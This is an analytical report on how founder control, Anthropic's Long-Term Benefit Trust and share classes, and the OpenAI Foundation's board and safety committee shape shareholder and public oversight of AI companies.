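At Meta, three proposals appear to have won a majority of the votes that Zuckerberg did not control. *Meta AGM Results* puts support among those votes at 87.3% for an annual vote on executive pay, 85.2% for ending the two-class share structure and 64.7% for publishing results by share class. With his votes included, the recorded support was 27.1%, 26.5% and 20.1%.

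Founder control also protects directors from the pressure that a poor vote can create at other companies. John Elkann, a Meta director, received 82.7% of the recorded vote but only 44.6% when Zuckerberg's shares are excluded. He had attended less than 75% of board meetings, but so had Dana White, who received 72.5% of the other votes. If each of Zuckerberg's shares had carried one vote, Elkann would have received about 55%.

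A founder's votes can also keep a proposal from returning. Under SEC rules, a company may leave out a proposal on a subject that won less than 5% of the vote when shareholders first voted on it, and the threshold rises after further votes. Because the founder's votes count toward the total, reaching 5% at Meta's 2026 turnout required support from about 16% of the other votes.

### Proposals about AI

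Shareholders voted on several AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2026, and the companies' boards opposed all of them. For Alphabet, the lower estimate below excludes only Page's and Brin's votes, and the higher one excludes all Class B votes.

| Request | Recorded support | Estimated support among other holders |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 31–38% |
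| Alphabet: report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23–29% |
| Alphabet: add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 9–11% |
| Alphabet: report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4–5% |
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta: assess the effect of AI chatbots on data protection | 6.6% | 21% |

Under one share, one vote, these AI proposals would have won more support but still failed. Founder control did hide majorities on pay and voting rights. Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, offers a rough check on these estimates. In December 2024, a proposal there about the sources of AI training data won about 36% of the vote, close to the estimates for similar proposals at Alphabet and Meta.

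Support was probably higher in 2024, when proposals for reports on AI-generated misinformation won between 15% and 20% of votes at both Alphabet and Meta. This suggests that roughly half of the other votes were in favour. The similar 2026 proposal at Alphabet won about half as much support, but support there for the request about training data held steady, at 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026.

The proposals seem to have had little effect. Alphabet answered most of them by pointing to its existing policies and reports. Its one visible change was a new Risk and Compliance Committee, which it created in October 2025 and which met once that year. Alphabet cited the committee when it opposed a proposal to add AI to the audit committee's charter. The committee more likely resulted from a lawsuit than from that proposal, though *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal may have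 influenced the company before the vote. Earlier in 2025, Alphabet had settled a derivative suit over antitrust violations by agreeing to create a board committee on risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years.

SpaceX and Anthropic have not been listed long enough to have a comparable record. The SEC has long required shareholders to own their shares for at least a year before submitting a proposal, so people who bought Anthropic shares at the listing will probably have to wait until November 2027.

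### Meta and children's safety

In 2024, activists who had long pressed Meta on children's safety proposed that the company report on whether it was reducing harm to children. The proposal won between 15% and 20% of the vote, so perhaps half or slightly more of the votes Zuckerberg didn't control were for it. Shareholders rejected another child-safety proposal in 2025.

In the 2026 version, the sponsors asked Meta to report on including child safety in its executive pay programme, arguing that this would raise the company's long-term value. PRI's investor database reproduces their text in *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program at Meta*. The proposal won 3.4% of the vote, or about 11% without Zuckerberg's votes, so his votes did not decide the result. Many funds may have wanted safer products but disliked using pay to get them.

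In 2025 Meta created two board committees, one for audit and privacy and one for risk and strategy, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026). It also met more than 50 shareholders, who together held 40% of its shares, to discuss subjects including AI and young people's safety. No public evidence connects these steps to the votes, and neither committee required Meta to change a product.

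State attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children, misled the public about the danger and illegally collected data on children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026. A former employee, Arturo Béjar, testified that Meta's internal studies had found far more harm to young users than the company admitted publicly. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a safety feature that he had promoted but few teenagers used. Meta settled on 26 August, still denying the allegations, and the judge approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

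Under Meta's settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide the number of likes from them, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed that does not use an algorithm to target them. An independent auditor will have extensive access to the company and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

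The states put the maximum payment at $17 billion, while Meta (2026) puts it at about $18 billion, spread over ten years. About $5.3 billion of Meta's figure depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making matching payments. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". Even the full amount would cost Meta less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year.

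The product changes probably matter more, and they came from litigation. The shareholder proposals were only requests for reports, and Meta could ignore them even if they passed. The attorneys general could question executives under oath, seek penalties and ask a judge to order changes, and Zuckerberg's votes could not block any of this. The proposals may have helped by drawing attention to the problem, but *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, credits pressure from advocates, families and attorneys general, and does not mention shareholders.

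Shareholders have had more success against Meta in court than at annual meetings. Pension funds with small stakes sued its directors for allegedly violating a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Meta had paid the agency $5 billion in 2019 over the same matter. The funds and the directors settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial and before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*, a Greek news report.

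However, the states' litigation took almost three years from complaint to settlement, and by then millions of children had used the products. The states also needed laws that Meta might have broken. An AI developer that releases a model whose dangers experts dispute may break no law, and a court may have nothing to act on until someone is hurt.

### What founder control can protect

Founders who seek extra votes usually say they need protection from investors who want quick profits. Anthropic designed its founders' votes partly to insulate them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The argument is stronger for spending on safety than for most other spending. Research on a new product may eventually reward patient shareholders, but much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who own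 no shares, so even a patient investor may want a company to spend less on safety than the public would.

Outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta gave little support to proposals for more AI oversight, so giving them control would not obviously make either company more careful. A founder who cares about safety could do more to promote it than those shareholders would.

Anthropic points to choices that cost it money. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of AI systems and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

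Anthropic made both choices before its founders had any extra votes, so the choices don't show that founder control is necessary. But most of its investors at the time were private and had chosen an unusual company, and public shareholders may be less patient.

Founder control doesn't seem to have hurt investors on average. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of promising companies can demand better terms, so the extra votes may be a sign of success rather than a cause. The figures also measure only returns to shareholders, not harm to anyone else.

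Relying on a founder with extra votes is risky because those votes protect whatever the founder wants to do. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes protected the company from short-term investors, but also from shareholders who wanted it to do more for children.

They also don't remove financial pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. Only $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it doesn't need to please investors immediately. Over several years it will need very large revenues or new capital, and releasing models quickly is one way to get them. If the founders began to put growth ahead of safety, public shareholders could not outvote them, but the four directors chosen by the Trust could outvote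 the other three.

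## The case for an independent trust: how Anthropic's board is chosen

Anthropic's co-founders and their lawyers designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust for decisions in which caution would cost shareholders money. They explained their reasoning in 2023, when the Trust could elect one of five directors. It can now elect four of seven, but it probably needs a board committee's agreement to fill the seat that would give it a majority.

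### Why the designers wanted a trust

The designers' argument starts with externalities, the costs or benefits of a deal that fall on people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but people who breathe its factory smoke usually can't. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the larger these effects are, the worse ordinary corporate governance serves outsiders. It thought AI's effects might be unprecedentedly large, from economic disruption to threats to humanity, and that laws and social norms had not caught up.

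PBC status does not solve this problem, because directors still answer only to shareholders, and companies often pay them in shares. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder" by giving the trustees Class T shares, which at first had a tiny claim on the company's profits.

The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so that they don't face the same temptation as shareholders. However, Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and a person can be loyal to a company without owning any of it. The argument from externalities is a good reason to give outsiders some power over the board, but it does not show that trustees picked by the company will use that power on outsiders' behalf.

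The designers gave the trustees power over directors because they saw little need for outsiders in everyday decisions. Anthropic expected public benefit and commercial success to usually go together, because its safety research depends on building expensive advanced models and rivals are more likely to copy a successful company's practices. The Trust was meant for extreme events. Anthropic's example was giving the company's leaders reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival might release a product first.

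There is also a practical case for leaving decisions to the board. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and another trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a think tank. People with such jobs can't study every model release, but they can choose directors who will. The disadvantage is that disagreements between those directors and the trustees cause delay.

The Trust's power grew in stages. Morley and colleagues describe a five-member board on which the Trust would elect one director, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, but needs more checks as it grows and affects more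 people.

The timetable did not depend directly on how dangerous Anthropic's models were. Fundraising is a rough proxy for that danger, because more money buys more computing power, but a company could develop a dangerous capability before its next milestone.

The designers also wanted a way to overrule the trustees. Nobody had tried this arrangement before, and trustees who choose their own successors could be hard to correct if they behaved badly. Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the Trust's powers:

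- The trustees and the shareholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree. This route closes once the Trust can elect a majority of the board, presumably because the trustees could then choose directors who would agree with them.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders votes for the change, whether or not the trustees agree.

The required supermajority rose as the Trust gained seats. Anthropic reasoned that it would have less need to experiment by then and that mistakes would be more serious.

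The shareholder override is hard to reconcile with the argument from externalities. The designers created the Trust because shareholders have too little reason to protect outsiders, but the override lets shareholders remove that protection. A high threshold helps, because shareholders with different interests seldom agree in large enough numbers to meet it. But they are most likely to agree when the trustees' caution is costing all of them a lot of money, which is when outsiders most need the Trust.

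### How trustees are chosen and held to account

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue the trustees for mismanaging it. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Its goal matches the company's, so the trustees must use their powers to maintain the same balance that a PBC's directors must maintain. They have no duty to put safety first. A trustee who wanted to stop a profitable release would have to justify doing so as part of that balance.

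The Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so its governing agreement lets others enforce its terms. Morley and colleagues list Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but do not mention the public. Trustees therefore risk a lawsuit more by intervening too often than by never intervening, because the company and its investors have little reason to complain about inaction.

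Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees in office elect their successors. Morley and colleagues say the short terms ensure that trustees regularly reassess one another. Short terms also make it easier to get rid of a dissenter, because a trustee who wants to confront management may not be re-elected if most of the others disagree.

According to Lichtenberg, one of the five trustee seats was empty in late October 2026, so the remaining four could tie. Neither of the 2023 accounts includes the trustees' pay. Financially disinterested trustees presumably cannot own Anthropic shares but can receive a fee.

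According to loops, the charter before the listing required advance notice to the trustees of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to oppose the plan, or to replace those directors. Both examples concern control of the company or its models, not the release of a model to customers.

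A Voting Agreement might also limit whom the Trust can appoint. The same charter mentioned this agreement and implied that the Trust was a party to it. Private companies often use such agreements to make shareholders vote for one another's board candidates, and they usually end when the company lists its shares. If this one is still in force and covers Class T, the trustees may have less freedom than the charter suggests. Neither the Voting Agreement nor the Trust Agreement was public on 7 October 2026, when loops urged Anthropic to publish both.

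### The share classes since the listing

| Class | Main holders | Votes | How it changes or ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Cannot convert into another class |
| N | Business partners, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer |
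| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | Ends with Class F |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | Ends some time after fewer than three co-founders remain |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of Class T directors | No expiry date |

The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), in which a lawyer compares Anthropic's seven drafts of its registration statement, reports that the first draft did not include it. Under that plan, public shareholders would have had a large say over the directors whom the Trust did not choose. The Founder LLC can now elect those directors by itself. The change also ended private investors' power to elect one of the seven directors, which they held before the listing through voting preferred shares.

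Class F does not carry a fixed number of votes. If Class A holders have *A* votes between them, the Class F share has:

*A* × 0.501 ÷ 0.499

The founders have about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote, however many shares the company issues. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million Class A shares in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later, it increased the number to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The 155 million extra shares were all new, so they would have diluted an ordinary shareholder's votes, but the founders still had 50.1% of the votes.

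Four of the seven founders can normally decide how to vote the Class F share, because each has one vote inside the Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that describes the final prospectus, adds that some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders.

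Only founders who remain in the LLC vote, so fewer people control the share as others leave. When three remain, two can decide. If the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the last three, they could settle most shareholder votes between them, even if they kept very little of their present wealth in the company. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over Class F.

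Employees' votes come from Class E. According to a close reading of the registration statement in the newsletter thezvi, these votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to employees who will not keep all the money themselves, though they may still want a high share price because it makes their gifts larger.

The founders' 50.1% and the Trust's seats give power over different decisions. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding them together as if they were shares of one vote.

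### Can the Trust get four votes?

The sources agree that Class T covers four of the seven board seats, but the Trust probably needs someone else's permission to fill one of them. The cover of the registration statement says that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for an exception. HeadTopics reports that the nominating committee has a say over one seat, which fits this wording, and thezvi also calls one of the Class T seats "trickier" than the others.

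If so, the Trust controls three of the seven seats, the Founder LLC controls three, and the Trust can fill or empty the seventh, shared seat only with the committee's consent. In the original design, the Trust would eventually have elected three of five directors, a majority. It can still elect three without consent, but three is now a minority of the board.

Suppose the Trust's three directors want to delay a model release, and the founders' three do not. All the directors attend, and Delaware's default voting rules apply.

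| Director in the shared seat | Votes to delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the delay | 4 of 7 | The motion passes |
| Opposes the delay | 3 of 7 | The motion fails |
| Seat empty | 3 of 6 | The vote is tied and the motion fails |

The Trust therefore can't be sure of stopping a release, because it needs the director in the shared seat or one of the founders' directors to agree. Replacing its own three directors would not help, since they already support the delay. If the director in the shared seat sides with management, the trustees can't remove that director without the committee's consent.

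The same arithmetic mostly applies to dismissing the chief executive, but Dario Amodei is also a director, and boards usually ask a chief executive to leave while they discuss dismissal. If he left and the shared seat was empty, five directors would remain, and the Trust's three could outvote the other two. If he instead stayed and abstained, three votes out of six would not be enough, because a motion needs a majority of the directors present. If the shared seat was filled, dismissal would take four votes whether he stayed or left.

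The Trust's three directors also can't act if the others stay away, because a meeting needs four directors unless Anthropic's bylaws set a different number. The director in the shared seat can give either the Trust's directors or the founders' directors the fourth director they need to meet and pass measures without the other side.

Anthropic had a rule that the chief executive broke tied board votes if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. It is unclear whether the company kept it. The rule would make no difference to a tied vote on delaying a release, because the motion would fail anyway. It would matter if management needed the board's approval for something, because a tie would otherwise block the proposal. Amodei would have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but he wouldn't need a casting vote, because a tie would leave him in the job.

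It therefore matters which decisions need the board's approval. If managers can release a model unless the board stops them, the trustees need a majority. If every release needs the board's approval, three votes and an empty seat might be enough to prevent one, as long as nobody has a casting vote. The members of Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to The Standard. Both appear to have been the Trust's choices. They are well placed to learn about a dangerous model early, but they would need two more votes on the full board to delay it.

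How much the shared seat weakens the Trust depends on the members and voting rules of the nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. If she had a veto, or if most members were founders or their choices, management could keep out any candidate it disliked. If most members were the Trust's own directors and the committee decided by majority, the trustees could usually get the candidate they wanted. But the full board normally chooses committee members, so removing an uncooperative member from the board would not guarantee the Trust a more cooperative committee.

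A shared seat could have advantages. With three directors on each side, neither the trustees nor the founders can run the company without persuading another director. An independent-minded director in the shared seat might approve a delay when the evidence was strong and reject one when it was weak. But the Trust was supposed to supply a majority that did not depend on management's goodwill, and a consent requirement gives up some of that independence.

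### Why Anthropic is a controlled company

Accounts of the filing disagree about why Anthropic counts as a controlled company. A Reuters report in The Standard attributes this to the Trust's power over the board, as does UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. The Legal 500 attributes it to the founders' share instead. It says Anthropic issued that share just before the offering so that it would already be a controlled company when trading began.

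The Reuters and CNBC explanation is probably right, since both reports give the reason stated in the filing. The difference matters because, if the Trust's power is enough to qualify Anthropic for the exemptions, the company can keep using them after the founders' share ends.

The Trust's power gives Anthropic these exemptions, which help Daniela Amodei keep her place on the nominating committee. That committee can apparently block the Trust's choice for the shared seat. Anthropic has not used every exemption. Financial Express reports that most of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and pay committees.

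### Could shareholders abolish the Trust?

Neither of the 2023 accounts specifies how large a supermajority could overrule the trustees. Earlier reports put the figure at 75% of voting power, rising to 85%. In 2024 *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the more basic worry that the Trust might have no real power, and that this might be immediately clear to anyone who read the Trust Agreement, which was not public. The Trust exists to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and its drafters could easily have left it too weak by accident.

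Anthropic staff have replied that the charter requires the Trust's consent. The charter in force before the listing supports them on this point. As loops reads it, converting Class T into ordinary shares required the consent of the Trust and of supermajorities of several other classes, and no other clause let shareholders overrule the trustees. Delaware law also offers some protection, because holders of a class of shares can generally vote separately on a charter amendment that would harm their rights. The trustees could therefore reject an ordinary amendment that stripped Class T of its powers.

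But the reply does not fully answer the criticism. Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the documents, state that a supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The two statements can both be true if the charter requires the Trust to agree but the Trust Agreement lets shareholders change the Trust itself, for example by replacing the trustees or instructing them to agree. Loops also concludes that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the Trust's own documents.

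The published documents therefore show that the Trust's designers deliberately included a way to overrule the trustees, but that an ordinary majority of shareholders could not vote the Trust out of existence. They do not settle how easy it was to overrule them, which depends on the exact threshold, whose shares counted towards it and whether the company could change either.

### Who can overrule the trustees now

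Since the listing, insiders appear to hold the power to overrule the Trust. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule it together with the employees, whose Class E shares carry votes on certain special matters.

A calculation with the older thresholds shows how much the founders' share changes the position. Suppose overruling the trustees takes a fraction *t* of all general votes, and Class F counts towards the total. If the founders are in favour, the fraction of the remaining votes they need is:

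(*t* − 0.501) ÷ 0.499

At a 75% threshold the founders would need 49.9% of the other votes, and at 85% they would need 69.9%. The other shareholders couldn't reach either threshold without the founders, even if they all agreed. The present rules give employees a separate role, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why outside investors can't overrule the trustees by themselves.

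This protects the Trust from investors who might hope to assemble a supermajority, abolish the Trust, run Anthropic for profit and sell their shares at a higher price. Now that Class F exists, they would also need the founders' support. According to UA.News, Anthropic warned investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer harder.

In 2023 Morley and colleagues justified the override as a protection for shareholders, most of whom did not run Anthropic. The override now depends on founders who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, so the danger from inside the company has grown. If the directors chosen by the trustees tried to dismiss Amodei, he and at least three other founders could direct the Class F vote and ask employees to help overrule the Trust.

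The main remaining safeguard is that employees could refuse. Many of them joined Anthropic because they care about AI safety, and their pledges to charity mean they will keep less of any gain. But they also work for the people asking for their votes. They would probably be more willing to defend the trustees in a clear dispute over safety than in one where they thought the trustees had misunderstood the technology.

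The trustees can also act faster at first, because they can remove three directors in a day by signing a document, while collecting employees' votes would take longer. But removing those directors would not by itself give the Trust a fourth vote, and a dispute over the shared seat could give the founders time to organise.

### When the founders leave

Class F has no fixed end date. The process for ending it starts when fewer than three eligible founders remain in the LLC for 90 days in a row. Libnanews reports that Anthropic then takes back the share after another 450 days, without paying for it, so the whole process lasts about a year and a half. Dissolving the LLC can also end the arrangement. Otherwise, the founders could keep control for decades, since all seven now work at the company and only three need to stay.

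When Class F ends, Class E ends too. The Trust keeps Class T, and Class A holders gain the power to elect the other three directors. The planned staggered board will slow any attempt to replace those directors, and public shareholders won't be able to elect a majority while the Trust exists. Thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point, although it will act through directors and may still need consent for the shared seat.

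Class T could also end or pass to someone else. According to The Standard, Anthropic said in its filing that it planned for this in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the new holder had no duty to humanity, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these are so easy to satisfy that they are a poor substitute for the Trust.

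## The case for nonprofit control: how OpenAI's board is chosen

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, chooses every director of OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can take the Foundation to court if it neglects its mission. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the OpenAI Group board, which they are supposed to oversee.

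### Why the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled and that capped investors' profits. Investors later pressed for a more ordinary structure. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business while the nonprofit funded work in areas such as health care and education.

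The two attorneys general objected to removing the nonprofit from oversight. In May 2025, OpenAI told California that the nonprofit would stay in control and own a large stake in the new public benefit corporation (OpenAI, 2025). The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over the conversion and lost (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*).

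OpenAI argues that the new structure lets it raise money without giving up its purpose. In *Our structure*, OpenAI says the Foundation has the same mission as the company, appoints its board and received 26% of its shares, then worth about $130 billion. If the company does well, the Foundation has more to spend on charity.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a different reason to accept the plan. Under state law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she wanted to put safety ahead of the company's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control and make sure it got a fair deal. Unlike the directors of most PBCs, OpenAI's directors answer to a charity that is accountable to public officials.

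Critics at Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, also preferred this outcome to the December 2024 proposal. Their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called it a substantial improvement but weaker than the structure it replaced. The nonprofit lost its control over the subsidiary's management, the power OpenAI had promised it to govern any AGI, and its claim to profits above the cap.

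### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's power over the board comes from OpenAI's Class N stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records OpenAI's commitments to the state. It gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, but omits the word "sole" when it gives the board the "power and authority" to remove them. Delaware's list of commitments makes the same distinction.

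Shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation can also remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain cites Article V of the company's charter, which lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. OpenAI's account of its structure doesn't mention their removal power, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* mistakenly described the Foundation's power as exclusive.

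Other shareholders would struggle to use this power while the Foundation has a large stake. Suppose each share has one vote, everyone votes, and the Foundation opposes the removal. If the Foundation holds a share *s* of the votes, the fraction of the other votes needed is:

(2/3) ÷ (1 − *s*)

The Foundation holds 26% of the votes, so the removal would need 90% of the remaining votes. Microsoft owned about 27% when the restructuring closed, so it could block the removal by siding with the Foundation. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 10%, the share of remaining votes needed would fall to 74%.

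Even a successful campaign would only create vacancies for the Foundation to fill, and it could choose people with the same views as the directors who had left. But directors might still hesitate to delay a profitable product if they could lose their seats for doing so.

The Foundation can replace OpenAI's directors at any time with only a vote of its own board. It can choose all of them, whereas Anthropic's Trust can probably choose only three of seven directors without anyone else's consent.

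Dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, is harder. Bylaws that the company adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). That report is second-hand but relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough, and the board used that power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The company now appears to have eight non-employee directors, so six must agree and three can block a dismissal. The Foundation could replace directors who blocked it, if enough of its own directors were willing.

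### The power to halt a release

On safety and security, OpenAI's charter replaces a PBC's usual balancing duty with a duty to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would be expensive would violate the charter.

But the mission does not always favour caution. A director could sincerely believe that people would benefit from having a model sooner, or that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival led. It would also be hard to prove that a director was thinking about money. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety and security issue, so outsiders don't know how much the rule covers. Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

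The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can act without replacing any directors. The memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. The committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own release standards.

A committee with these powers could have ordered the delay directly in the earlier example, in which trustees had three weeks to stop a release. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the OpenAI committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays.

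Kolter can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings. He receives the information that directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about AI safety. If managers hide a problem from the board, these rights won't help him find it.

The Foundation can also ask OpenAI for staff, research and access to models, free of charge. If they disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. Anthropic's trustees have a weaker right to information, because Anthropic can refuse some requests. By early September 2026, however, Not For Private Gain (2026) had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone specifically to oversee OpenAI.

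The committee's exact powers remain uncertain because its contract with the company and the September 2024 board resolution setting out its authority are not public. California's attorney general is entitled to see the contract. The memorandum refers to developing models as well as deploying them, so the committee should have some say over training and internal testing, though the contract may define that role more narrowly.

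The memorandum requires only the committee's chair to stay off the company's board. The other members may serve on both, so company directors could hold most of the committee's seats.

### Independent directors and other approvals

Most of the company's directors must be independent, which means they can't be employees or managers, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's own board decides who meets this test.

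Altman is the only employee on OpenAI's board, so the board easily has an independent majority if independence only means not working for the company. Not For Private Gain argues that most directors have other ties to OpenAI's business. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. A customer's chief executive may have business reasons to avoid a fight with OpenAI's management, even if the customer doesn't want OpenAI to take more risks.

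The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for some decisions:

- changing its mission or its governance guidelines
- selling the company or material assets
- issuing more of OpenAI's Class N stock
- creating or issuing other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B stock
- changing its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Foundation's Class N rights

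The exception allows the company to pay for acquisitions with Class B stock. That could reduce the Foundation's percentage of the shares and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors.

### How the Foundation could give up control

The Foundation keeps its rights to appoint directors and approve these decisions only while it holds OpenAI's Class N stock. Its own board decides whether to give up the stock.

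The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. Surrendering the Class N stock isn't listed, though it would probably count as a change of control, which the memorandum doesn't define. The states could also argue that directors who gave away control had violated their duty to the mission.

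Because notice does not give California a veto, the state would have to go to court if the attorney general objected and the Foundation would not back down. The notice is incomplete until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, both of which would help the state prepare a case.

The memorandum doesn't make the safety committee's powers depend on the Class N stock, so those powers might survive if the Foundation gave up control of the board. The company's contract with the Foundation would probably determine whether they did. Even if they survived, the Foundation could no longer replace directors who tried to weaken the committee.

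### Enforcement by two states

OpenAI and California must settle disputes over the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no penalties, and neither party can end it alone. California and Delaware can also enforce the duties of the Foundation's directors to its mission and the public. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could intervene if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

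Such a case would probably be hard to win. Experts often disagree about how dangerous a model is, and a judge may be reluctant to overrule directors who studied the question. The states also rely heavily on OpenAI for information. Senior company officials must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year, but nothing about what they discuss is public. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission.

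The states may have their own reasons to avoid confronting OpenAI. California's memorandum opens with praise for the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created and the tax revenue it will generate, and it commits the company to keeping its headquarters in the state. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may care less about AI safety.

Even so, Anthropic's Trust appears to have no equivalent public enforcer. Attorneys general supervise charities such as the Foundation, but the Trust is a private purpose trust. The lawyers who helped draft it don't mention a state official among those who can enforce its terms, although the full terms could give one a role. If Anthropic's trustees ignored a serious danger, those with a clear right to sue them would be the company and investors who might profit from the risk. At OpenAI, a public official with no shares in the company could sue.

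### The same people on both boards

OpenAI's published list of directors and its later announcements imply the following membership, if nobody has left since:

| Board | Directors |
|---|---|
| Foundation and company | Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince |
| Foundation only | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano |

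If the company's board makes a bad decision, the Foundation can remove the directors responsible, but those directors and their colleagues would cast most of the votes. Not For Private Gain warns that if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over the company's board will be "effectively meaningless". That power would then mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

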